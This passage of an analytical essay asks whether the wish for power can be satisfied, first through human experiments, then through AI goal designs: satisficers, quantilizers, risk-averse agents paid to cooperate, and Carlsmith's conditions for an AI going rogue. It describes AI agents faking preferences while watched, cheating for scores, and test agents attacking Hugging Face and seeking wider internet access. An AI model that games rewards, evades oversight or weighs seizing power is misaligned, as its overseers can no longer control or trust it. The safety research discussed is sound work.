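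The failure could also come much sooner than that. Karnofsky thinks growth might speed up enormously if people could copy minds, or build AI that did the same work. An economy that doubled every year would reach the limit set by the number of atoms within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it within 20. Energy would again be a tighter limit. If humanity's energy use doubled every month, it would equal the Sun's whole output in under four years, which is too little time to reach even the nearest other star, more than four light years away.

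An agent that plans ahead can also foresee the ceiling. Cineas's question troubled Pyrrhus before he had sailed for Italy. If an agent wants as many years of growth as possible, it should slow down at once, as in the half-the-gap model. A total growth factor of 10⁷⁰ allows 8,100 years at 2% a year but about 161,000 years at 0.1%. An agent that wants as much power as possible has the same reason to gather power now whether the limit is a thousand years away or a billion, so it can decide later what to do at the ceiling.

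## Whether people who gain power stop wanting more

Most people stop seeking power long before they approach a physical limit. A head teacher who never applies to run the school district may have as much power as she wants, or she may just think she wouldn't get the job. If she has enough, her desire for power can be satisfied and the limit will never affect her, but if she has only given up hope, she would take more power as soon as someone offered it.

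Psychologists and economists have studied the desire for power by offering people small amounts of power, or by asking them to remember or imagine having it.

### Freedom from other people

A powerful job can bring influence, which means power over other people, and autonomy, which means freedom from other people's power. The two don't always go together. A manager with forty staff and a domineering boss has plenty of influence and little autonomy, while a novelist with a private income has the reverse.

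*To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?* (Lammers, Stoker and colleagues, 2016) reports nine studies in Europe, the United States and India that tested whether people want power for autonomy or for influence over others. Some studies measured how participants experienced power, and others changed that experience. Experiencing power as autonomy predicted a desire for it, but experiencing it as influence did not. Gaining autonomy also satisfied the desire for power, whereas gaining influence did not change it. Lammers and colleagues conclude that people want power to control their own fate and have little interest in controlling others.

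An agent that wanted power only for autonomy could have enough power far below the limit. Once nobody else could tell it what to do, it would have no more autonomy to gain. It might still need a lot of power to protect its freedom, as Hobbes's farmer did when he wanted the hill above his fields, but how much would depend on its neighbours.

Six earlier experiments pointed the same way. In *Power and choice*, Botti, Inesi and colleagues (2011) suggested that power over others and choice in one's own life both satisfy a need for personal control, so people who lack one will want more of the other. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control*, participants read about a boss or an employee and imagined being in that role. They were then told they could buy ice cream or glasses from a shop with three options or from one with fifteen. Those who had imagined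 being powerless were willing to drive further or wait longer to get to the shop with more options. In other experiments, people who had lost some choice became keener to have a powerful position.

*Power and Choice* also reports a threshold. Once people had either power or choice, adding the other did much less for them. This fits the idea that people can have enough control, but diminishing returns don't prove it, since each addition may still be worth something. To show that a desire is satiable, an experiment would have to find a point where people stopped caring about getting more.

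Comparing people who imagined being bosses with people who imagined being employees also leaves it unclear which role made the difference. Imagining power may have satisfied the bosses, or imagining powerlessness may have upset the employees. Only a third group that imagined neither role could settle this. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, reviewed 399 studies and found that 64.4% compared high power with low power without such a group.

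### About as free as buying groceries

If people want power for the sake of autonomy, they presumably expect influence to bring them autonomy. Leach, Weick and Lammers tested this in *Does Influence Beget Autonomy?* They asked 298 students at a European university to spend seven minutes describing an event from their own lives. One group described a time when they controlled other people, another a time when they had no control over others, a third a time when they were free from others' control, and a fourth a time when they were under it. A fifth group described their last grocery trip. The students then rated how much control they had had over others and over what happened to themselves.

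The researchers combined the results with data on another 498 people from earlier experiments, including two of the nine studies by Lammers and colleagues, with 205 participants in the United States and 181 in India. The table compares how free people felt when they remembered controlling others with how free each of the other groups felt. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

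| Comparison group remembered | Difference in autonomy felt by people who remembered controlling others |
|---|---|
| being under others' control | 1.41 higher |
| having no control over others | 0.15 higher |
| buying groceries | 0.09 lower |
| being free from others' control | 0.70 lower |

People who remembered having influence felt about as free as people who remembered shopping. Both estimates are imprecise, so there could be a moderate difference in either direction. But the researchers had expected influence to clearly increase autonomy, and they did not find that it did. They suggest that people in charge have to look after those below them and answer to those who evaluate them.

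In a second study, 266 students answered questions about their lives in general. Those with more influence over others reported slightly more control over their own lives (a correlation of 0.21). The link was strongest among people with little power and mostly disappeared among those with more power.

This result makes it harder to tell from someone's behaviour whether their desire for power can be satisfied. Suppose a woman wants to be her own boss and expects promotion to make her one. Each promotion gives her more staff, more meetings and a new person to report to, so she applies for the next. She could seek power for her whole career and look insatiable, although a modest amount of freedom would have satisfied her. Leach and colleagues mention some evidence, from the last of the nine studies, that people at the very top of an organisation, with nobody above them, might get that freedom.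 They add that research rarely reaches people in that position.

Most of their own evidence comes from students aged about twenty, whose memories of controlling others presumably often involve small amounts of power, such as in babysitting or group coursework. People who have held much more power, such as presidents, might remember it differently.

There seems to be no published exact replication of either the nine studies or the six experiments. The closest is *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"*, which repeated a 2009 experiment that also distinguished influence from autonomy. The original experiment, with 113 participants, found that both kinds of power made people readier to act but had opposite effects on stereotyping. The replication, with 295 participants, found no effect on readiness to act and only partly reproduced the effects on stereotyping.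 This is a reason for caution about experiments of this type, though it doesn't refute the later work on why people want power.

### Paying to decide for a stranger

Economists have instead tested whether people will pay for influence when autonomy is not at stake. In *Preferences for Power*, Pikulina and Tergiman (2020) describe an experiment in which two players would each receive $12.30 unless the first paid for the right to set the second player's payment. The price varied from round to round, up to $2. A player who paid could give the other any amount from nothing to $16.30.

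Some players might have paid because they wanted the other person to be richer or poorer. To check, the researchers later offered each player who had paid a plain choice between the result she had bought and the $12.30 each that she could have had for free. A player who cared about the result should choose it again, while one who had only enjoyed deciding should take the $12.30 each. About 28% of players paid only when they got to decide. Including those who also cared about the result, 36% valued the power itself, and 47% valued neither the power nor the result.

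The players who liked power wanted to decide what happened, not just affect it. Almost nobody paid for the sake of power when paying meant that a computer would pick the other player's pay at random. Few did when the recipient was a charity instead of a person. When players could give at most $12.30, and so could no longer raise the other's pay, about as many paid for power, but they paid less. This may be because they had a narrower range of options or because they missed the chance to be generous.

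In *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) let players spend up to $2 on the power to change a partner's pay, and every cent they spent widened the range of possible changes. If each dollar lets a player raise or lower the pay by up to $3, for example, a player who spends $1 and then gives her partner an extra $1.50 has spent 50 cents more than she needed to. Players often bought more power than they used, though they learned nothing between buying it and using it. Many also spent as much on the power to change their partner's score in worthless points as on the power to change their partner's pay.

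It made no difference whether the partner knew who had decided, so the players were probably not paying for recognition. Gidseg concludes that they liked having options over someone else's outcome, including options they never used. Boredom could also explain their choices, since a player who buys nothing has nothing to do in that round. The players who bought the most unused power were those who sometimes raised and sometimes lowered their partners' pay. They may have loved power or just been playing around. Gidseg has published her data and code as *Allures of Power Data* (2026), so other researchers can look into this.

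*Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) is the cleanest test so far. It recruited 1,800 people in six countries. Each participant first made ten choices about how to divide points, worth real money, between two strangers. One option gave both strangers 2,000 points. The other gave one stranger 3,000 and the other an amount that the researchers varied until they found the point at which the participant was indifferent between the options. The participant could then choose between the same two options for a new pair of strangers, or let someone else choose, and the researchers measured how much she would pay to make the choice herself.

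She considered the two results equally good, so she had no reason to pay for a better one. The other person's choice would not affect her earnings, so her own freedom was not at stake, and nobody would see what she did. She was in the same position as the agent that could put a park, a school or flats on the empty plot and did not care which. If power is only a means, she should have paid nothing.

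Gomez-Martinez and Herz could find a point of indifference for 1,514 people. Of these, 41.4% would pay to keep the decision, 39.8% would pay nothing, and 18.8% would pay to avoid it. People who would pay more were also more favourable to authoritarian government and gave less weight to equality when dividing the points.

This is good evidence that some people value influence over others for its own sake, though it also suggests that most of them don't value it very much. Those who would pay to decide gave up an average of 8.2% of a 2,000-point payment, or about 14 pence. Some may have been reluctant to give up a role they had just been playing, rather than keen on power itself. The experiment also can't explain why people value influence. They may have come to love it for its own sake because of what it usually brings, as Mill thought people do.

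The taste for influence seems to matter less when people's own money depends on who decides. In *Decision Rights*, Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018) had players bid for the right to make a choice that would affect both their own pay and a partner's. They varied how much freedom of choice, power over the partner, and protection from the partner's decisions came with the right. Depending on the analysis, a dislike of interference best explained the bids of 56% to 77% of players, and the evidence that players wanted power was weak.

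These results can be reconciled if many people have a mild taste for influence, which shows when they have to give up only a few pence for it, and a much stronger wish to stop others from controlling them. Autonomy would then remove most of their desire for power, but not all of it.

None of the economic experiments tested whether people stop wanting more power once they have some. The players had power over one or two strangers for a few minutes, and nobody followed up with them afterward.

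### Happiness and having enough

Kifer and colleagues reported in 2013 that being powerful increases people's wellbeing, one of several benefits of power that Schaerer and colleagues list. This may be because power makes people feel authentic, according to the Nautilus article *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self*. A person who feels free to be herself has something close to autonomy, so the finding fits the view that people want power in order to be free. It also fits Mill's view that people could be happy just to have power.

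This kind of evidence cannot show whether happiness keeps rising at the top, because it comes from people far below it. People may also overstate their own wellbeing, especially if they think someone in their position ought to be happy.

Someone can be happy and still want more, as a tennis player who loves the contest may be very happy and want another match tomorrow. According to a review of research by the psychologist Guinote, power intensifies people's desires, so they work harder for whatever they consider important. In one experiment that Nautilus describes, participants who felt powerful spent longer on a geometric puzzle that had no solution. If Guinote is right, a promotion might make a keen gardener more eager to garden, but it might also make someone who cares about power want more of it instead of satisfying her.

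The desire for wealth may run out sooner than the desire for power. Pikulina and Tergiman quote the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who thought that people who are moderately comfortable pursue power rather than wealth, and may then seek wealth only as a means to power. If he was right, a billionaire who keeps making money after he has bought everything he wants may be after power, which a study of his spending would not show. Someone who has reached first place might also stop seeking status but still want to be able to do more.

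### Who is left at the top

The people who reach the greatest power may be unlike the people in these experiments, because those who are easily satisfied drop out on the way up. Suppose 1,000 people start at the bottom of an organisation and 10 of them will never have enough power. After each promotion, each of the other 990 has an even chance of deciding that she has enough and not applying again. Everyone who applies is equally likely to be promoted. Insatiable people make up 1% of the applicants at first, but on average they make up 24% of those still applying after five promotions and 91% after ten.

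Even if the experiments correctly show that most people want only a little power, we could therefore still learn almost nothing from them about presidents. The same would be true if everyone started out with the same desire for power and gaining it made them want more.

The behaviour of rulers is hard to interpret for other reasons. George Washington gave up the American presidency after two terms, although no law required him to. Xi Jinping began a third term as China's president in 2023, five years after the legislature abolished the limit of two. Neither decision by itself shows whether the man had as much power as he wanted. A ruler may stay because he fears what his successor would do to him, as Hobbes would expect, because he likes the palaces, like Wintrobe's tin-pot dictators, or because he wants to finish something. A ruler who leaves on time may have wanted to stay but lacked the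 support of the army or the courts.

Even an exact count of the rulers who tried to outstay their terms would therefore group together rulers with different motives, and it would miss those who wanted to stay but saw no chance. It would be more useful to compare rulers who could expect a safe retirement with rulers who could not. Boris Yeltsin resigned as president of Russia at the end of 1999, and his successor, Vladimir Putin, immediately signed a decree protecting him from prosecution. If fear usually keeps rulers in office, many more should leave when they are promised such protection and believe the promise. A ruler who wanted power for its own sake would stay anyway. One resignation proves little, though, and Yeltsin was also ill and unpopular.

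### An experiment with managers

A better study would give people real power for years and separate influence from autonomy and safety. Suppose a company with several hundred branch managers agreed to assign three changes by lottery. Some managers would get autonomy, meaning head office would stop overruling them about their own work. Some would get safety, meaning a job and salary guaranteed for ten years. Some would get influence, meaning twice as many staff to direct. Each change would have its own draw, producing eight groups, including one with all three changes and one with none.

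After two years, the company would offer every manager authority over another ten people in return for part of her salary. The new authority would cover only decisions between options she had shown she considered equally good, such as two ways of sharing out a bonus. A manager who just wants the branch to be well run would therefore have no reason to give up salary for it. This method is borrowed from Gomez-Martinez and Herz.

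| Why managers want power | Change that should most reduce what they would pay for more |
|---|---|
| to be free from others' control | autonomy |
| to be safe | a guaranteed job and salary |
| to have a certain amount of influence | twice as many staff |
| to have as much influence as possible | none of the three |

If managers who already had autonomy and safety still paid for more influence, that would be the best evidence yet that they wanted power for its own sake. If they kept paying as their staff grew, no amount of power the company could offer would satisfy that desire.

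The company could also create a limit on a small scale by letting a few managers keep buying authority until they directed everyone available. It could then let them either pay a yearly fee to keep the position or give it up and start again in a new branch. A manager who wanted to hold power would pay the fee, while one who had enjoyed gaining it might prefer the new branch. If she enjoyed overcoming resistance, she would ask for the most difficult branch.

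## Whether an AI agent can be given a goal that is satisfied

The designers of an AI agent can try to choose what it wants, whereas a company can't choose what its managers want. If the designers could give the agent a goal that needs only a modest amount of power, it might stop seeking power far below the limit. Even an agent that wanted power for its own sake might do this, as long as it wanted only a certain amount.

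### Four ways to limit a goal

The most obvious design is to give the agent a target quantity, such as exactly a million paperclips. The designers could instead give it a utility function that levels off, so that each further paperclip adds less than the one before. They could make it a satisficer, which accepts any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Or they could make it risk-averse over resources such as money and computing capacity, so that it prefers a fairly certain small gain to a huge one it might miss.

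Only the goal of reaching a target quantity is satiable in the strict sense. An agent whose utility function levels off without becoming flat would still take another million paperclips if it had to give up nothing for them. Satisficing limits how hard the agent searches, so a satisficer could aim to gain as much power as possible and still accept a plan that got it 60 units out of 100. Risk aversion limits what resources the agent will gamble for, whatever its final aim. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which recommends this design, says that aim could be anything from following instructions to making paperclips.

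### Counting to a million

Bostrom argued that a limited goal need not limit effort. Suppose an agent assigns utility 1 to there being exactly a million paperclips and 0 to anything else. It makes them, counts them, and is 99% sure it has the right number. A second count would make it 99.9% sure, which would raise its expected utility from 0.99 to 0.999. A third would make it 99.99% sure. Each further count adds a tenth as much expected utility as the one before, but the gain never falls to zero.

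As *A Little Puzzle about Termination* describes the argument, the agent keeps testing, and acquiring resources for more tests, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. For an agent that cares only about having its million paperclips, no other action does, because better cameras, more computers and guards for the warehouse would all make it a little more certain that it has them.

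A penalty for effort would make the agent stop. If the penalty is 0.001 per count, the agent makes the second count, which gains 0.009, but not the third, which gains only 0.0009. If it is 0.0001, the agent also makes the third count and then stops. As with the agent that bought six units of power, cutting the penalty to a tenth does not make the agent do ten times as much. But the penalty has to cover everything the designers want to limit. If it covers only the agent's own electricity use, the agent could build a second machine to do the counting.

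The designers could instead set a threshold, telling the agent to make it at least 99% likely that there are a million paperclips. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* raises the objection that the agent could never be fully certain that it was 99% certain, so it would start checking that too. This seems right if the agent wants its confidence to be accurate. But the threshold could be a rule in its program that makes it stop when its estimate reaches 99%. A thermostat works this way, turning off the heating when its thermometer reads 20 degrees without checking that the thermometer is accurate.

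A target level of power is harder to stop at, because extra power protects against having too little. Suppose an agent wants at least 60 units but can only estimate how much it has, with a standard error of 5. The chance that it has enough is 50% when its estimate is 60, 84% at 65, 98% at 70 and 99.9% at 75, so it goes well past its target. If it wanted between 55 and 65 units, too much would be as bad as too little, so it would aim for 60, though it might still want better instruments for measuring its power.

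### When good enough leads to power

A satisficer that accepts 99% confidence doesn't need to count again. However, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends Turner's theorem about rearranged goals to many agents that don't choose the best option, including satisficers.

In the earlier example, an agent could pull a lever that switched it off or go through a door to a library or a laboratory. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and the agent picks at random among those worth at least 2. In four of the six possible orders, shutdown and one of the rooms are both good enough, so the agent pulls the lever half the time. In the other two, shutdown is not good enough, so it never pulls the lever. Over all six orders, it pulls the lever one time in three, exactly as often as an agent that always chooses the best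 outcome. If there were a thousand rooms, and shutdown and 499 of them were good enough, it would pull the lever only one time in 500, even though shutdown would satisfy its goal.

This is not much like wanting power, because the theorem also covers an agent that ignores its goal and picks outcomes at random. Such an agent usually ends up behind the door because most of the outcomes are there. Turner and Tadepalli emphasize that someone could redirect the agent from the lever to the door by changing its settings. They speculate that learning methods will become easier to redirect as they become more useful, since people want AI systems they can direct to many different tasks.

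The theorem does not cover an agent that pulls the lever regardless of its settings, so designers could try a satisficer that always chooses shutdown when shutdown is good enough. In the three-outcome example, it would pull the lever in four of the six orders. But shutdown is rarely good enough for an agent with work to do, and such an agent might find taking over a city to get the work done as acceptable as any other option.

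The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers to avoid such plans. A quantilizer starts from a range of ordinary plans, such as those a human employee might suggest. It ranks them by how well they serve its goal and picks at random from, say, the top 1%. If one ordinary plan in a million would be a disaster, the agent picks a disastrous one at most one time in 10,000. An agent that always chose the top plan might pick the disaster every time.

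That guarantee weakens when the agent makes many choices. If it picks from the top 1% at each of three steps, it can make a disastrous sequence of steps up to a million times as likely. Hard tasks are also a problem. Suppose one ordinary plan in 100,000 would cure a disease, and a tenth of those plans involve seizing control of the hospitals. The quantilizer would nearly always suggest something useless. If its users kept asking until they got a plan that worked, there would be a one-in-ten chance that it involved seizing the hospitals. Forethought, discussing its own proposal, also says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

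Jobst Heitzig and others have worked on aspiration-based agents, which aim for a given expected result and treat overshooting as a failure. An agent that aspires to a 99% chance of having made a million paperclips does not recount them, because that would raise its confidence above 99%. But a gamble can have the same expected result as a modest plan. An agent that aims to make an average of 1,000 paperclips could take a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a million. Its designers therefore need another rule for choosing among the plans that meet its aspiration, and choosing at random would give it the same problem as the satisficer.

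### What an agent weighs before seizing power

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has tried to set out the conditions for an AI agent to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in ways its designers did not intend. The agent has to be able to plan, to think of going rogue, and to care about results far enough ahead for the power to be useful. An agent that has to finish a coding task in ten minutes may not have time to break into other computers, even if that would help.

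Seizing power also has to be worth it to the agent, which depends on five things. Carlsmith illustrates them with an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company and go on the run. Her satisfaction is how happy she is with her job and salary. Her ambition is how much she wants the $10 million, given the life she would have to lead. Her inhibition is how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and her failure aversion is how much she wants to avoid outcomes like getting caught. The fifth is how likely she thinks she is to succeed.

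Carlsmith does not give a formula, but a simple one shows how these might combine. If *p* is the chance of success, the agent seizes power when

*p* × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − *p*) × failure aversion > satisfaction

Suppose an agent's ambition is 1, its inhibition 0.1 and its failure aversion 0.2.

| Satisfaction without seizing power | Chance of success above which it seizes power |
|---|---|
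| 0 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 45% |
| 0.6 | 73% |
| 0.85 | 95% |
| 0.95 | none |

In the last row, seizing power could add only 0.05 to the agent's satisfaction, which is less than its dislike of what it would have to do, so it would refrain even if it were certain to succeed. A nearly satisfied goal can therefore be enough to keep an agent from seizing power if the agent has some scruples.

A limited goal may not be enough to restrain an AI agent that has nearly as much power as it is possible to have. Carlsmith points out that a superintelligent agent might have so many ways of taking over the world that it could find one its inhibitions did not rule out, and so little chance of failing that failure aversion made no difference. It would then take over if it saw any advantage in doing so. Bostrom's agent might, since it always sees some advantage in being more certain about its paperclips. Carlsmith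 thinks people should try to avoid giving any AI system so much power.

An agent that wants power for its own sake is a difficult case for this approach. Designers can satisfy it only by giving it power, which may also raise its chance of seizing the rest of the power. They could satisfy it safely only if it wanted power over something that nobody else needed, such as a simulated world.

### Ten cents a day

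Forethought, a research organisation, suggests training AI agents to be risk-averse and then paying them to cooperate. Its example is an agent whose utility from resources worth *w* dollars is

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*)

This gives 0.63 for $100, 0.98 for $394 and 0.99995 for $1,000. No amount of money gives more than 1, so having more than $1,000 is hardly better than having $1,000.

Suppose the agent thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe and otherwise leaves it with nothing. Rebelling then has an expected utility of 0.5. The payment needed to match this depends on how likely the agent thinks people are to keep their promise to pay.

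| Chance that people pay | Payment needed |
|---|---|
| 99% | $70 |
| 90% | $81 |
| 75% | $110 |
| 51% | $394 |
| 50% or less | no amount is enough |

Forethought calculates that the $394 comes to about 10 cents a day if the agent discounts future payments by 10% a year. But an agent that valued every dollar equally and was only 51% confident in the promise would need to be offered 98% of the universe.

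An agent can be satisfied by too little money. Forethought warns that a much more risk-averse agent would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. Designers have a lot of room to make the agent less risk-averse. An agent 10,000 times less risk-averse than the example would need $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which could still be a good price for a superintelligent agent's work.

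Preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe looks foolish, so a clever agent might abandon the preference on reflection. Forethought answers that the preference is consistent, so nobody could lead the agent through a series of trades that was certain to leave it worse off. The agent does not become more willing to take risks as it gets richer, and if it dislikes a gamble, it also dislikes taking many independent gambles of the same kind. This seems a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but a consistent preference can still be foolish, as with Parfit's example of a man who ignored pain on Tuesdays.

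The larger weakness is that payment works only while the agent thinks it is more likely to be paid than to succeed in a rebellion. Forethought accepts that an extremely powerful agent might be too sure of winning, but such an agent would have very little to gain. If it were certain of both a $2,000 payment and a successful rebellion, rebelling would add only about two billionths to its utility. Even the slightest inhibition would then stop it from rebelling, though an agent with no inhibitions would still rebel.

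### Meeting cheap wants

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, discusses preferences that developers never intended an AI to have but could easily satisfy. For example, training might produce an agent that wants high scores. If it can earn them only by doing well on tasks, it has a reason to cheat. Its developers could instead give it a high score every time, unless they caught it undermining their control. Redwood Research compares this to hunger, which is harmless in people who have enough to eat but drives many people to steal if they have no other way to get food.

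To find out how much is enough, the developers would offer the agent a choice between a guaranteed reward and, say, a 99% chance of getting whatever it wanted most among the things that take few resources to provide. They would adjust the guaranteed reward until the agent was indifferent. If all its wants took few resources to satisfy, it would then try to take over only if its chance of success was more than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would keep providing the reward. An agent that was 90% confident they would do so would need a chance of about 89%.

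The agent may also have wants that are hard to satisfy. Redwood Research gives the example of an agent whose motives are nine parts easy to satisfy and one part ambitious. If its developers satisfy the easy wants, ambition may drive nearly everything it does, because it no longer has to work for the other things it wants. Redwood classes several wants as hard to satisfy, including influence over the version of the model that does the most important work, and rewards that the agent wants because they bring long-term power.

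Satisfying an agent may also make it put in less effort. For example, a model that expects full marks may give up after its code fails a few tests. Forethought replies to a similar worry about risk-averse agents that a utility function that levels off describes which gambles an agent prefers, and need not affect how hard it works for another dollar. Redwood Research suggests further training to restore the effort, but fears that this could make the agent care less about the rewards that are easy to provide. Designers may therefore have to choose between an agent that tries very hard and one that can be satisfied.

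### Whether training would give the intended preference

Nobody can write a utility function directly into a modern language model. Developers reward some answers and hope the model learns the right preference from them, but it may not. Its behaviour in training could fit several preferences, and a model with an ambitious goal might act as if it were risk-averse until its developers stopped watching.

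Forethought thinks risk aversion is easier to teach than most goals. It is hard to tell whether a million lines of code do what the user wanted, but a simple calculation shows which gamble a risk-averse agent should take. Risk aversion is also compatible with many other aims, so an agent that ended up wanting paperclips could still be safe if it was cautious about how it got them. The agent would have to be risk-averse about paperclips as well as money. If each dollar always bought one more paperclip and the agent valued every paperclip equally, it would have no reason to be cautious with dollars. Forethought makes the plausible but untested conjecture that training an agent to be cautious with money would also change how it valued paperclips, because otherwise it would have to become irrational or wrong about what money can buy.

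Testing an agent by giving it a real chance to take over the world is unsafe, so Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) used gambles instead in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then asked it to choose between a safe option called "Cooperate" and a risky one with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger than those in training.

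| Method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| no training | 2% |
| adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |
| training on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| training on examples of good answers | 70% |

Models of other sizes and from other developers showed similar effects. In another experiment, a model trained to grade answers scored risk-averse reasoning above reasoning that was too bold or too cautious 99.6% of the time, so recognising the right answer was evidently much easier than giving it.

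These effects are large for such a distant extrapolation, but Zhang and colleagues say the method is not yet reliable enough to serve as a failsafe. A model that made the safe choice 70% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of making it ten times in a row, if the choices were independent. The prizes and probabilities of each gamble were also written out, and the model received nothing whichever option it chose. It may have learned to answer this kind of question without acquiring the preferences its answers describe.

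### What current models seem to want

For the same reason, the untrained model's 2% is poor evidence of a drive to acquire resources. The risky option had the higher average prize, so a student solving a probability problem might have chosen it too.

Redwood Research tried an informal version of its procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic. The model could choose either a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for good work, or a 90% chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wanted most. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose the donation, and in the other it refused both. The model generally denied having preferences of its own. Two trials are weak evidence, and a model with such preferences might deny them if it thought its developers would disapprove.

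Behaviour in realistic tasks is more informative. During a test, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that the agents' main goal seemed to be to find out how the test scored them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in an interview the next month that the agents had also done many things because they might be useful in general, such as working hard to get better internet access.

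Instrumental convergence predicts this behavior, which also fits Gwern's comparison with savings, which people keep without knowing what they will spend them on. We can't tell from these observations whether the agents wanted power for its own sake or as a means to something else, because they all had a task that better internet access might have helped with.

### When training turns a means into an end

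Turner argued that training could make agents want power for its own sake, much as Mill thought people come to love money. Forethought also expects training to reinforce a drive for resources. It doubts developers could easily prevent this, and proposes shaping the drive so that small, safe gains nearly satisfy it.

Training can lead an agent to seek power for its own sake because it rewards what the agent does, whatever its reasons. Suppose extra computing capacity helps with 95 of 100 training tasks and makes no difference to the other five. An agent that always takes the extra capacity scores the same as one that takes it only when it helps, so training favours neither. If taking it lost a point in the other five tasks, the more selective agent would do slightly better. Developers who wanted an agent to seek power only as a means would therefore need many tasks in which gaining power lowered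 its score.

It is also unclear what an agent learns when rewards do separate the two. Turner and Tadepalli note that rewards change a network's behaviour without ensuring that it will pursue those rewards in new situations. An agent that has learned to gather computing capacity might be pursuing high scores, finished tasks or the capacity itself, or it might gather capacity just out of habit.

Researchers could test for these motives by giving an agent chances to gain capacity after it had finished its task. Taking the extra capacity should carry a penalty, such as a few points off the agent's score. The table shows when the agent would be expected to take it anyway.

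| Why the agent gathers capacity | It may get more tasks | It will get no more tasks | It will get no more tasks, and its usual method no longer works |
|---|---|---|---|
| for the present task | no | no | no |
| as a precaution | yes | no | no |
| from habit | yes | yes | no |
| for its own sake | yes | yes | yes |

The last column matters because an agent with a goal looks for another way to reach it, while one with a habit is more likely to repeat what used to work or give up. To find out whether training was responsible, the researchers could train a second copy of the agent on tasks in which extra capacity never helped. If only the first copy kept gathering capacity, that would be good evidence that training had led it to pursue capacity for its own sake.

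The agent would have to believe that no more tasks were coming, which may be hard to arrange if the model often suspects it is being tested. An agent that wanted power badly enough might also turn down a little capacity to look harmless and get more later. So the researchers would learn more from an agent that took the capacity in all three situations than from one that refused it. They could then keep offering it more on the same terms, in a sealed system, to see whether it was ever satisfied.
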